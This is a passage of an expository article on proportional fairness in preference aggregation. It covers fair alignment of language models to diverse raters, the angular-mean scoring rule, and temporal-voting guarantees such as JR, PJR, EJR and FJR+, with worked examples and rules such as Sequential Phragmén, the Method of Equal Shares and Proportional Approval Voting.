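Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the favourite colours of 1,000 simulated people. The worst-served group got 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under a common training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). People preferred the proportional model's answers to those of the untrained model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO. On a more realistic set of prompts, the worst-served group got 50% of its share instead of 38% when raters differed over style, but only 14% instead of 13% when they differed over the level of expertise. Kim and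 colleagues attribute the weaker effect to noise, since another language model had to judge which group each response suited. They call the results initial evidence, which seems fair. The mathematics works well for two responses, but a language model can give countless responses to a prompt.

Other researchers avoid the problem by keeping several models. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) learn each pattern of preference separately. In a controlled test without noise, this raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The algorithm in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) also learns separately for each group, but the developer must define the groups in advance.

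In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to reduce n people's rankings to k representative ones, which could stand for k preference models. One of their conditions concerns positions. For example, an alternative that 40% of people rank in their top three should be in the top three of at least two out of five representative rankings. They prove that k rankings meeting this condition always exist and can be found efficiently. The same is true of a condition that protects voters who share a set of favourites, but not of a condition on pairs, under which if 40% of people prefer A to B, two of the five rankings must also place A above B, for every pair at once.

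With k = 1 all these conditions become trivial, because the single ranking has to reflect only what everybody agrees on. If a developer keeps five models, some rule still has to combine them when they disagree. A single scoring vector can be proportional only in a different sense, by matching different people's preferences on different comparisons.

### The angular mean

Baharav and colleagues looked for a fixed scoring vector that satisfies individual proportionality. They group people who have the same scoring vector into one voter type. If a type makes up a share α of the population, the collective ranking must agree with that type on at least a share α of all pairs of alternatives, on average over the long run.

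This standard is easier to meet than one based on the share of disputes won, because it also counts pairs on which everybody agrees. Under the ordinary average, a 30% minority at 90° to the majority wins 26% of the disputes but agrees with the rule on 63% of all pairs. The ordinary average fails the standard only when the groups are more than about 146° apart, where the minority's agreement falls below 30%. At 180° its agreement is zero.

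Baharav and colleagues' solution is the angular mean, the vector θ that minimises

α_1 · angle(θ, θ_1)² + α_2 · angle(θ, θ_2)² + ... + α_n · angle(θ, θ_n)²,

where θ_i is the scoring vector of type i and α_i is its share of the population. The ordinary average, scaled to length 1, minimises the same sum with straight-line distances in place of angles. The difference is greatest for people who strongly disagree with the rule. Turning a vector so that it is 170° from a minority instead of 180° reduces the squared straight-line distance by less than 1%, but it reduces the squared angle by 11%. Under the ordinary average, then, a minority has the least pull when it is most opposed.

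With two groups, the angular mean lies at an angle δ from the majority and φ − δ from the minority. It minimises (1 − α)δ² + α(φ − δ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − α)δ = α(φ − δ), so δ = αφ. The minority's share of the disputes is δ/φ = α, so a 30% minority wins 30% of them, whatever the angle between the groups. If the groups are 150° apart, the angular mean for this minority share is 45° from the majority, while the ordinary average is only 19° from it.

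The general theorem is that, for any number of types and features, the angular mean satisfies individual proportionality if the alternatives come from a spherically symmetric distribution. Under such a distribution, two vectors separated by an angle θ agree on a share (π − θ)/π of pairs, so it is enough to prove that the angle between the angular mean and type i's vector is never more than (1 − α_i)π. For a type with a 30% share (α_i = 0.3), the limit is 126°.

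The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the angular mean were 140° from a 30% type. Moving the mean vector away from the type by 2π × 0.3, or 108°, along the great circle through both would bring it round to 112° from the type on the other side. The move may also take it farther from the other types, so the proof has to work out by how much.

Baharav and colleagues limit this loss with a theorem from geometry. If a triangle on a sphere and a flat triangle have two equal sides and the same angle between them, the third side is no longer on the sphere than on the flat surface. For each type this gives an upper limit on its new squared distance, and part of that limit depends on whether the move starts out towards the type or away from it. These parts cancel when added up over all types, because at a minimum no small step in any direction can improve the sum. If l is the original angle to type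 i, what remains is

change in the sum ≤ 4πα_i · ((1 − α_i)π − l).

The right-hand side is negative whenever l is greater than (1 − α_i)π. The new vector would then have a smaller sum than the supposed minimum, which is impossible.

The angular mean has no known formula when there are many types, so a computer has to approach it step by step. The search can in principle get stuck, though the ordinary average is usually a good place to start. Small errors do little harm, because a vector within 1.8° of the angular mean lowers each type's agreement by at most one percentage point.

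### What kind of compromise it is

The angular mean can give great weight to a factor that voters barely care about. Suppose 70% of voters care almost entirely about sending food to nearby organisations, and 30% care almost entirely about sending it to distant ones. Both groups give poverty a slight weight. Their vectors, with closeness first and poverty second, are (0.996, 0.087) and (−0.996, 0.087), which are 170° apart. The ordinary average is about (0.98, 0.21), close to the majority's view. The angular mean is about (0.56, 0.83), so poverty becomes the most important factor.

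The minority gets its share here mainly because poverty is unrelated to distance, so ranking by poverty sometimes favours a nearby organisation and sometimes a distant one, much as a lottery would. There is still some merit in letting the point everyone agrees on decide. But if neither group cared about poverty, the definition would not settle whether it should count for or against a recipient. The vectors (0.59, 0.81) and (0.59, −0.81) would do equally well, and a tie-break would have to choose. The published weights of such a rule may therefore be hard to defend, even if they are easy to read, because they need not resemble anybody's reasons.

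The lottery effect depends on spherical symmetry. If nearby organisations always served poorer areas, ranking by poverty would amount to ranking by closeness, and the minority would lose again. Independent features are spherically symmetric only if they follow normal distributions with equal variance. Baharav and colleagues call the assumption natural when features are independent and expressed as percentiles, but independent percentiles fill a cube evenly, and a cube does not look the same from every direction. The assumption may still be a reasonable approximation. Baharav and colleagues also ran simulations with stretched distributions and found that the angular mean stayed proportional on the real voters' vectors.

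### Fairness within each batch

A rule that gives every type its share of the pairs on average over the long run can still give a type less than its share in a single batch, meaning a set of alternatives that the rule ranks together. Baharav and colleagues therefore also ask whether every type can get its share in each batch. No fixed scoring vector can guarantee this.

Suppose two groups have exactly opposite views, and the organisations in a batch lie almost on a straight line when plotted by their features. Any scoring vector then ranks the organisations from one end of the line to the other. One group agrees with every pair in that ranking and the other with none. Such batches are rare but do occur. Rounding does not cause this result, because for every batch size from three upwards the theorem uses a population in which each group's share is a whole number of pairs.

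Larger batches reduce the problem because many alternatives are unlikely to line up. The upper bound on the gap between long-run and per-batch proportionality is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the bound. This holds for any fixed scoring vector and does not require spherical symmetry.

A rule that adapts to each batch can do better. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) introduced Proportional Sequential Borda, which builds a ranking from the top down. It puts the Borda winner first, reduces each voter's weight in proportion to the points the voter gave the winner, and repeats with the remaining alternatives. Under this rule, a type with a share α always agrees with the ranking on at least a share α of the pairs in every batch, rounded down to a whole number of pairs.

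For example, seven voters rank four organisations A, B, C, D and three rank them D, C, B, A. The plain Borda count gives the majority's ranking, and the three voters agree with none of its six pairs. Proportional Sequential Borda also puts A first. But only the seven gave A points, so only their weight falls, which gives the three more influence over the next place. As 30% of the voters, the three are entitled to agree with 30% of the six pairs, which is 1.8, or one pair after rounding down.

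Proportional Sequential Borda always ranks the Borda winner first, and it starts afresh with every batch. If a system gives each donation to the top-ranked organisation, the results are therefore the same as with the plain Borda count, and the same majority can win every round. The rule is more useful at 412 Food Rescue, where a dispatcher sees a list of twelve organisations, because the list may include some of the minority's favourites.

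The angular mean has a milder version of this weakness. Agreeing on the pair means agreeing on the winner when there are two alternatives, but with ten, only nine of the 45 pairs involve the winner. A voter can therefore agree with the ranking on a fair share of the pairs and still rarely like the organisation that gets the food. Baharav and colleagues leave decisions other than rankings for future work.

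### Tests on three datasets

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on scoring vectors from 137 voters in the Moral Machine, 404 in a study of kidney allocation and 19 in the food project. The rules were the ordinary average, the angular mean, the geometric median (which minimises the sum of unsquared straight-line distances), the Borda count and Proportional Sequential Borda. Each rule ranked the ten alternatives in each of 2,000 random batches, and every voter counted as a separate type.

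They report each rule's result as a level, which is the worst-off voter's share of agreement divided by that voter's share of the population. A level of 1 is a pass. On the original kidney data, the five rules score between 132 and 135. These levels are so high because each voter is only 1/404 of the population. The worst-off voter agrees with about 33% of the pairs. The table gives all the long-run results as levels.

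| Data | Average | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Kidney | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Food | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Moral Machine, two features | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Kidney, two features | 0.07% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 19% |
| Food, two features | 10% | 15% | 4% | 9% | 30% |

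On the original data, the choice of rule makes almost no difference. The voters' vectors are similar, with an average angle between them of 21° for the Moral Machine, 57° for kidneys and 62° for food, and the average and the angular mean differ by at most about 1°. The Moral Machine figure probably understates disagreement between people, because each of its 137 "voters" is a country, with one vector fitted to everybody's pooled answers. Any minority within a country had therefore lost its influence before the test began.

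To create more disagreement, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features in each dataset that divided the voters most. For kidneys, these were a patient's history of alcoholism and criminal record. With only these features, the rules give very different results. Under the ordinary average, the worst-off kidney voter agrees with the result on fewer than 0.1% of pairs. The angular mean raises this to 0.8%, and Proportional Sequential Borda raises it to almost 20%.

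The angular mean passes in all three cases, as it should, while the ordinary average fails in two. However, the plain Borda count does better than the angular mean for the worst-off voter on two of the three datasets, and the geometric median does better on one. In a further test with randomly drawn voter weights, even the ordinary average scored higher than the angular mean on the two-feature Moral Machine data, with a level of 2.4 against 1.5.

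The case for the angular mean is stronger when voters form a few opposed clusters. Baharav and colleagues drew random groups of voters from the two-feature data and kept only the groups with very widely spread opinions. As the number of voters increased, the levels of the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda rose roughly in proportion, so the worst-off voter's actual agreement stayed about the same. The levels of the other three rules remained around 1 or below, so under those rules the worst-off voter's agreement fell towards zero as the group grew.

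The kidney result also shows how little individual proportionality requires when each voter is a separate type. With 404 voters, a rule must agree with each one on only 0.25% of the pairs. The angular mean agrees with one voter on just 0.8% of pairs, which is still more than three times the requirement. Proportional Sequential Borda has an even weaker formal guarantee, because 1/404 of 45 pairs rounds down to zero. Its results in the table are far better than the guarantee requires.

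Deciding each pair by coin toss would serve the worst-off voter better than any of the five rules did, on both the original and the reduced kidney data. Each voter would agree with the result half the time on average, which satisfies long-run individual proportionality whenever no type makes up more than half of the population. The standard therefore protects minorities only weakly, since a rule can meet it while ignoring everyone's preferences.

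The weakness arises because the standard counts voters as one type only if their scoring vectors are identical. If 121 of the 404 voters shared a vector, they would be one type, entitled to agree with 30% of the pairs. If their vectors differed by a tenth of a degree, they would be 121 types, each entitled to 0.25%. The angular mean would hardly change and would probably still serve them well, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that. Estimated scoring vectors are almost never identical, so a useful guarantee has to cover groups whose members agree only some of the time.

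## What counts as a group's fair share of the decisions

Lackner and Maly proposed a guarantee for "closed groups", which Chandak and colleagues describe as groups whose members always cast the same votes and never approve anything an outsider approves. Few real groups meet this description. Listing the groups that deserve protection has a different problem, because the list may leave out the people who most need it. Researchers therefore prefer definitions that apply to every possible set of voters. Under these definitions, a group's fair share depends on its size and on how often its members agree, and anyone can calculate both from the votes.

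### Agreement and entitlement

A group agrees in a round if all its members approve at least one common alternative, even if their other votes differ. For example, someone who approves a film and a concert agrees with someone who approves the same film and a football match.

If a group S agrees in k rounds, it is entitled to

⌊k · |S| / n⌋ decisions,

where |S| is the number of members, n is the number of voters and the brackets mean rounding down. Thirty voters out of 100 who agree in all of 50 rounds deserve 15 decisions. If they agree in only 20 of the rounds, they deserve six. Chandak and colleagues put the same condition in terms of size: a group that agrees in k rounds deserves ℓ decisions if it has at least ℓ · n/k members. In effect, the group gets a proportional share of the rounds in which it agrees, although decisions in other rounds can also count towards that share.

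Three definitions use this entitlement:

- Justified representation (JR): if a group is entitled to at least one decision, at least one member approves at least one decision.
- Proportional justified representation (PJR): if a group is entitled to ℓ decisions, there are at least ℓ decisions that some member approves. It can be a different member each time.
- Extended justified representation (EJR): if a group is entitled to ℓ decisions, at least one member approves ℓ or more of them.

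Any sequence of decisions that satisfies EJR also satisfies PJR, and any that satisfies PJR also satisfies JR. Each definition has a weak form that covers only groups that agree in every round. For example, if all the voters agree in nine rounds out of ten and each wants something different in the last, they are entitled to nine decisions as a group, but the weak forms guarantee them nothing.

The names JR, PJR and EJR come from research on electing committees. Bulteau, Hazon and colleagues (2021), in *Justified Representation for Perpetual Voting*, adapted JR and PJR to repeated decisions. Chandak and colleagues added EJR and proved that, whatever the votes, some sequence of decisions satisfies it. Bulteau and colleagues also asked 190 people which outcomes they found desirable in simple examples. About half had ideas of fairness that matched the framework, which is limited support for it.

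### Four voters and eight rounds

An example from Chandak and colleagues brings out the difference between PJR and EJR. The table lists the alternatives that each voter approves.

| Voter | Rounds 1 to 6 | Rounds 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | a, b |
| 2 | a, c | a, c |
| 3 | d | e |
| 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 are half of the electorate and agree on *a* in all eight rounds, so they are entitled to four decisions. Voters 3 and 4 agree on *d* in six rounds, which entitles them to three.

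The sequence (b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f) satisfies PJR. Voter 1 approves the first two decisions and voter 2 the next two, so the pair has four between them, but each has a satisfaction of only 2. A single voter out of four deserves two of the eight decisions anyway, so these two have gained nothing from agreeing with each other. Choosing a in the first four rounds would have doubled their satisfaction without reducing anyone else's.

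EJR rules this sequence out because it requires at least one of voters 1 and 2 to approve of at least four decisions. The sequence (d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a) satisfies EJR and gives each of the four voters a satisfaction of 4.

However, EJR requires only one member of the group to reach the group's entitlement. The sequence (b, b, a, a, d, d, e, f) also satisfies EJR, and it gives voter 1 a satisfaction of 4 and voter 2 a satisfaction of 2.

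In larger groups, the guarantee helps more people than this suggests, because it also applies to every part of the group. Suppose 30 out of 100 voters agree in all 100 rounds. At least one of them must approve 30 decisions. The other 29 form a group entitled to 29 decisions, so one of them must approve at least 29, and so on down to the last voter, who must approve at least one. The 30 voters therefore approve at least 15.5 decisions on average, about half their proportional share of 30. Under PJR, all 30 could approve only one decision each.

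### Why the definitions do not demand more

The formula may seem to give groups too few decisions. A group with 30% of the voters that agrees in ten out of 50 rounds is entitled to only three decisions, which is 30% of those ten rounds, while 30% of all 50 would be 15. Another formula would give the group more: its share of all the rounds, up to the number in which it agrees, which here is ten. Committee elections work much like this, since a group large enough for three seats only has to agree on three candidates.

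With repeated decisions, this demand can be impossible to meet. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with twelve voters and six rounds. In the first round, voters 1 to 4 want x, voters 5 to 8 want y and voters 9 to 12 want z. In each of the other five rounds, no two voters want the same thing.

Two voters are a sixth of the electorate, so under the generous formula any two who agree in the first round deserve one of the six decisions. At most one voter in each block of four can therefore go without a decision. Suppose x wins the first round. Then six people, three from each of the other two blocks, must get their way in the remaining five rounds, which is impossible because each round can satisfy only one person. Under the standard formula, each pair is entitled to 1 × 2/12 of a decision, which rounds down to zero.

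Within each of the three blocks, members agree with one another in the same round, but only one block can win that round. Unlike seats on a committee, decisions are not interchangeable, because a group whose members agree only about Monday gains nothing from a decision about Tuesday.

Chandak and colleagues prove by construction that even a slightly more generous formula can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose 1,000 voters face 30 rounds. In each of the first 20 rounds, every possible set of 45 voters has an alternative that its members approve and nobody else does. In the last ten rounds, no two voters agree. A group that agrees in 20 rounds normally needs 1,000/20 = 50 members to deserve one decision. If the requirement were lowered to 45, the first 20 decisions would satisfy at most 20 × 45 = 900 voters and the last ten would satisfy one voter each, so at least 90 voters would get nothing.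 Yet any 45 of them would deserve a decision, because they agreed in the first 20 rounds.

No real vote offers that many alternatives. A more modest goal is to meet the stronger demand whenever the votes allow it, but Chandak and colleagues show that no online or semi-online rule can always do this. When every round has just two alternatives, such as yes and no, the generous version of PJR is always possible, according to earlier work by Freeman and colleagues cited by Chandak and colleagues.

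Guarantees can also lower the voters' total satisfaction. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) finds that the loss from JR becomes negligible when there are far more rounds than voters, while the loss from PJR and EJR can remain large. For example, suppose ten out of 100 voters always agree and the other 90 each want something different. Over 1,000 rounds, always choosing the most popular alternative gives a total satisfaction of 10,000, all of it for the ten. JR requires one decision for each of the other 90, which reduces the total only to 9,190. PJR and EJR require ten decisions for each of them, which reduces it to 1,900. This example is extreme, and with two blocs of 51% and 49% of the voters, sharing the rounds proportionally lowers the total by only about 2%.

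### Groups that agree only in part

JR, PJR and EJR count a round towards a group's entitlement only if every member agrees. A group can leave out a persistent dissenter and claim a slightly smaller share, but this doesn't help when a different member dissents each round.

Suppose there are ten voters and four rounds. Four of the voters all agree in the first round, and in each later round three of them agree while a different one dissents. All four agree in only one round, which entitles them to 4/10 of a decision. Any three of them agree in at most two rounds, and any two in at most three, so each of these smaller groups is entitled to at most 6/10 of a decision. These entitlements all round down to zero, although the four voters are 40% of the electorate and nearly always want the same thing.

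Phillips and colleagues cover this case with a definition called EJR+. Suppose there are τ rounds in each of which at least σ members of the group approve the same alternative, though not necessarily the same members each time. At least one member must then approve ⌊σ · τ / n⌋ decisions. This requirement doesn't apply if, in every round where all the group's members agree, they all approve the decision. In the example, at least three members agree in all four rounds, and 3 × 4/10 = 1.2, which rounds down to 1, so the group deserves one decision.

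EJR+ still protects a group only if all its members agree at least once. Full justified representation (FJR), which Phillips and colleagues also adapted from committee elections, drops this condition. An example from Teh shows what FJR adds. Three voters choose between a and b in three rounds. In each round, a different voter wants a and the other two want b. Choosing a every time gives each voter a satisfaction of 1, which is enough for both EJR and EJR+. Choosing b every time would give each voter 2.

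FJR bases a group's fair share on what its members could have secured for themselves. The group names a set of rounds and may control a proportional number of them, rounded down. It can't choose which ones, so its benchmark is the satisfaction it could guarantee every member even with the worst selection of that size. The actual decisions must give at least one member this much satisfaction. In the example, the three voters are the whole electorate, so they control all three rounds and could guarantee everyone a satisfaction of 2. Choosing a every time therefore violates FJR.

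Phillips and colleagues prove that some sequence of decisions always satisfies EJR+ and that some sequence always satisfies FJR. In September 2026, Teh proposed a stronger definition, FJR+, that implies both. For each round r, let h_r be the largest number of group members who approve the same alternative. The sum of these counts is the highest total satisfaction the group could reach if it made every decision itself. FJR+ requires that some member approve at least β decisions whenever

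h_1 + h_2 + ... + h_T > n · β.

Suppose six of ten voters have the counts 4, 3, 3 and 2 over four rounds. If they made all the decisions, their total satisfaction could reach 12, an average of 2 each. They are 60% of the electorate, and 60% of 2 is 1.2, so at least one of them must approve at least one decision. EJR+ guarantees this group nothing, because the largest product of σ and τ is 3 × 3 = 9, which is less than the number of voters, 10.

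When the sum is exactly n · β, FJR+ sometimes requires only β − 1. The simpler definition would always require β in such cases. Teh shows that this definition can also be satisfied, but it is not known whether a suitable sequence can be found in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Teh gives a polynomial-time method for FJR+ itself.

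Another of Teh's examples shows how much the older definitions, FJR and EJR+, can miss. Five voters vote in three rounds. Voter 5 always wants c. In each round, two of the other four want a and two want b, and the pairings change so that any two of them agree exactly once. If c wins all three rounds, voter 5 has a satisfaction of 3 and the other four have 0, yet this outcome satisfies both definitions. Even an ordinary count of approvals would not have chosen c, which gets only one vote in each round. FJR+ rules the outcome out because the four voters' counts add up to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which is more than five.

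### Checking a record of decisions

An organisation's decisions may fail one of these guarantees even if its voting rule provably meets it. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue, for instance, need not follow any rule when they make the final choice. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* that outside considerations may determine some or all of the outcome. An auditor may also have no access to a vendor's software, or no reason to trust it. A definition that depends only on the votes and the decisions lets the auditor test the result directly.

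The obvious test is to compare what every possible group deserves with what it got, but this is practical only for small electorates. The 19 voters in the food dataset that Baharav and colleagues used form 524,287 groups, which a computer can check quickly, whereas 100 voters form more than 10^30.

Elkind and colleagues prove that checking JR, PJR or EJR is coNP-complete, even with only two alternatives. A violation is easy to confirm once someone points out the group, but no polynomial-time method can establish that no such group exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The weak forms are hard to check too. Part of the proof shows that finding a group that always agrees can be as difficult as finding a large set of people in a social network who all know one another, a well-known hard problem.

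Elkind and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for one of the easier cases, in which new alternatives can appear but old ones never leave, and voters do not change their minds about any of them. Organisations that receive donations could fit this description if none of them ever dropped out, but on any realistic list some will.

Polynomial-time tests exist for EJR+ and FJR+ whatever the votes. These stronger guarantees are easier to check because adding a person to a group can destroy complete agreement but never lowers the counts h_r. An auditor who suspects that some group is below a certain level of satisfaction can therefore test everyone below that level together.

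The test for FJR+ checks each level β from 1 to T. At each level, it collects all the voters who approve fewer than β decisions. For each round, it finds the largest number of these voters who approve the same alternative, then adds up these numbers over all rounds. If the sum is more than n · β, the decisions fail the test. A sum of exactly n · β needs a further check. In the example with five voters, the voters below level 1 are the four who approve none of the decisions. Their sum is six, which is more than five, so the decisions fail and the test identifies these four as under-represented. With 100 voters, 1,000 rounds and ten alternatives per round, the test takes roughly 11 million elementary steps, which is trivial for a computer.

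A sequence that passes this test also satisfies EJR and PJR, so an auditor can often confirm the older guarantees without solving the hard problem. But a sequence can fail FJR+ and still satisfy EJR.

The named group is everyone below some level of satisfaction. Its members may be the pantries in one part of town, or they may have little in common apart from losing, and the auditor would have to look at their votes to find out. The test also requires a record of what each voter approved in every round, including the alternatives that lost, so a system's designers should store this from the start.

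### What the definitions leave out

All of these definitions count rounds equally, so a group's share may consist entirely of decisions that its members hardly care about. Teh points out that JR, PJR and EJR do not guarantee that a group will get its way in any particular round, even one in which all its members agree.

Rounding down also matters when there are few rounds. *Temporal Elections* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2024) applies PJR to groups of one, so each of n voters is entitled to 1/n of the rounds in which they approve anything, rounded down. With 100 voters, a voter without allies is therefore guaranteed nothing in fewer than 100 rounds. Some rounding is unavoidable because a single decision cannot be divided.

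*Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) compares the usual entitlement with a slightly more generous one for groups that agree in every round. Under this second formula, based on the Droop quota, a group deserves ℓ decisions if it has more than ℓ · n/(T + 1) members. In a single round with 100 voters, 51 who agree would be entitled to the decision, whereas the usual formula guarantees it only if all 100 agree. But the Droop quota does little for people without allies. Both formulas also set only minimums, so a majority can get more than its share. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters always agree and the other 40 each want something different. Over ten rounds, the 60 are entitled to six decisions and nobody else is entitled to any. If the majority wins all ten, the result still satisfies every definition from JR to FJR+. Over 100 rounds, however, each of the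 other 40 would be entitled to one decision.

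## Three voting rules that give groups their share

An organisation can use a definition of fair shares to check past decisions, but it also needs a rule for making new ones. Chandak and colleagues studied three rules from committee elections, which differ in the information they need in advance and the guarantees they meet.

| Rule | Information needed in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | None (online) | PJR |
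| Method of Equal Shares | The number of rounds (semi-online) | Weak EJR |
| Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) | All the votes (offline) | EJR |

EJR implies both PJR and Weak EJR, but neither of those implies the other. PJR covers more groups, while Weak EJR guarantees more to individual members of the groups it covers.

Suppose five voters make five decisions between A and B. Three always approve only A, and two always approve only B. Choosing the most popular alternative each time would give A five times. All three rules choose A three times and B twice, but they differ in when they choose B.

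### Sequential Phragmén

Lackner and Maly adapted Phragmén's method to repeated decisions, so that each decision is a load of 1 for its supporters to share. Every voter starts with a load of zero, and the rule then repeats three steps in each round:

1. For each alternative c, work out the level s_c that its supporters' loads would reach if it won.
2. Choose the alternative with the lowest level.
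3. Raise the loads of the voters who share the cost to that level.

If x_i is voter i's load so far, the level is

s_c = the smallest value of (1 + sum of x_i over S) / |S|, over all groups S of voters who approve c.

Chandak and colleagues compare this to pouring water into a tank where each supporter's load is a column. One unit of water fills the gaps above the shortest columns first, and s_c is the height of the water's surface. If four supporters have loads of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the water covers the first three columns up to a height of (0.6 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.53. It doesn't reach the top of the fourth, so that voter gets the decision with no added load.

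With the five voters, the rule works as follows.

| Round | Level if A wins | Level if B wins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | A |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | B |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Whichever alternative loses the tie wins round 5. The minority gets its first decision in round 2, and neither side ever waits long.

To see why the rule satisfies PJR, suppose that 30 of 100 voters agree in 20 rounds, which entitles them to six decisions, but they get only five. Their loads then add up to at most 5. In any round where they agree, choosing their shared alternative would have brought them to a level of at most (5 + 1)/30 = 0.2, so the winning alternative must have had a level of 0.2 or less. At least 15 of these 20 rounds went to alternatives that none of the 30 approved, so the other 70 voters carried the whole load of 15. But each of those 70 took on at most 0.2 in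 these rounds, because loads never fall and no winner's level was above 0.2. Together they carried at most 70 × 0.2 = 14, which contradicts the load of 15. The general proof by Chandak and colleagues follows the same steps with variables instead of these numbers.

Bulteau and colleagues had conjectured that no polynomial-time method could find decisions satisfying even Weak PJR, but Sequential Phragmén finds such decisions in polynomial time without seeing future votes.

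However, the rule does not satisfy Weak EJR. Chandak and colleagues show this with ten voters whose approvals stay the same for ten rounds. The table compares these voters' satisfaction under Sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares.

| Voters | Approve | Satisfaction under Phragmén | Satisfaction under Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a, b | 10 | 10 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | a, c | 5 | 7 |
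| 8, 9 | b, c | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | b | 5 | 3 |

Voters 4 to 9 all approve c in every round. They are six of the ten voters, so Weak EJR requires at least one of them to approve six decisions. Sequential Phragmén alternates between a and b, so each of them approves only five. This still meets PJR's requirement for the group, because at least one of them approves each of the ten decisions.

The sequence fails EJR only narrowly, since changing one b to c would give voters 4 to 7 six decisions each and satisfy EJR. Equal Shares avoids the failure by choosing a seven times and b three times, but it leaves voters 8, 9 and 10 worse off. Anyone who cares most about the least satisfied voters might therefore prefer the sequence that fails EJR.

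### The Method of Equal Shares

Peters and Skowron proposed the Method of Equal Shares for committee elections in 2020, and it is also in use for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public spending. In the version for repeated decisions, each voter i starts with a budget b_i of 1, and each decision costs

p = n/T,

so the voters together have exactly enough money for all T rounds. Supporters of an alternative split its price as equally as their budgets allow. An alternative c is affordable at a maximum payment of ρ if

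sum of min(b_i, ρ) over all voters i who approve c ≥ p.

In each round, the rule chooses the alternative that is affordable at the lowest ρ. Each supporter of that alternative then pays ρ, or whatever they have left if that is less.

With five voters and five rounds, the price is 1. A costs each of its three supporters 1/3, while B costs each of its two supporters 1/2. A therefore wins the first three rounds, after which its supporters have no money left, and B wins the last two.

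The minority gets its share only at the end, so the rule is sensitive to mistakes about the number of rounds. If the organiser expects ten rounds, the price falls to 1/2 and A's supporters can afford it six times in a row, so B wins no rounds if the series stops after five.

The proof of Weak EJR uses the amounts that members of a group have paid. Suppose there are 20 rounds, so the price is 5, and 30 out of 100 voters agree in every round. They are entitled to six decisions, but suppose no member approves more than five of the decisions made. At the end, some member must have less than 5/30 = 1/6 left, since otherwise the group could still afford an alternative it agrees on. That member has spent more than 5/6 on at most five decisions, and so paid more than 1/6 for at least one of them.

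Before the first time any member paid more than 1/6, every member had paid for at most five decisions, at no more than 1/6 each, and so had at least 1/6 left. The 30 members could therefore have bought their shared alternative for 1/6 each, which would have been cheaper than the alternative that won. This is a contradiction, because the rule always chooses the cheapest alternative.

The argument depends on the group agreeing in every round. If the members agree only in the early rounds, a larger group can outbid them then, and later they may have money left but no shared choice to spend it on. Chandak and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and ten rounds, so the price is 10. In the first seven rounds, 70 voters approve a and 30 approve b. In the last three, the same 70 approve c, while each of the 30 approves a different option.

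Alternative a costs its supporters 1/7 each and b costs 1/3, so a wins the first seven rounds and uses up the majority's money. The 30 voters still have 30 units in total, enough for three decisions, but in the remaining rounds no two of them want the same thing, so they can't afford any alternative and the rule stops early. Another method must decide those rounds, and the usual ones choose c each time. The minority then gets nothing, although its agreement in seven rounds entitled it to two decisions. On the same votes, Sequential Phragmén would choose b in rounds 3 and 6, while the minority still agreed.

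The rule can stop early even without opposing blocs. Borodin and Lueger describe an example with two voters and two rounds. The voters split the price of 1 for a decision they both like, which leaves each with 1/2. They then want different things, and neither can pay for the second decision alone. To make the remaining decisions in such cases, Chandak and colleagues used Sequential Phragmén in some of their work, and also a strategy that looks for the alternative closest to being affordable.

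The rule does satisfy PJR if it does not stop early. In that case, the voters have spent all their money, and only on decisions they approve. A group with 30% of the voters has paid 30% of the total cost, so its members must have supported at least 30% of the decisions. An operator can therefore spot a possible failure by checking whether a group is building up money that it may never be able to spend together.

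EJR can fail even when the voters spend all their money. Suppose five of eight voters always want b, while the other three agree on a for ten rounds and then each want something different for six. The five spend all their money on b in the first ten rounds, and each of the three later buys two decisions alone. The three get six decisions between them, but each approves only two, and EJR requires at least one of them to approve three. Chandak and colleagues also considered an offline version of the rule, which can decide the rounds in any order and starts with the cheapest, but it has the same weaknesses.

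### Proportional Approval Voting

PAV, which goes back to Thiele's method, gives a score to every possible sequence of decisions and picks the highest. Each voter's first satisfied round adds 1 to the score, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on:

PAV score = sum over all voters i of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/U_i),

where U_i is voter i's satisfaction. A voter with no satisfied rounds adds nothing.

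For the five voters, three As and two Bs score

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 2 × (1 + 1/2) = 5.5 + 3 = 8.5.

Four As and one B score 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) + 2 × 1 = 8.25, and two As and three Bs score about 8.17. PAV therefore chooses A three times and B twice. The votes are the same in every round, so all ten possible orders have the same score.

The falling weights make the result proportional. If every satisfied round counted as 1, the score would be the total number of approvals, and A would win every time. Under PAV, moving from the 3–2 split to 4–1 would add 1/4 for each of A's three supporters but subtract 1/2 for each of B's two supporters, so the total score would fall by 1/4.

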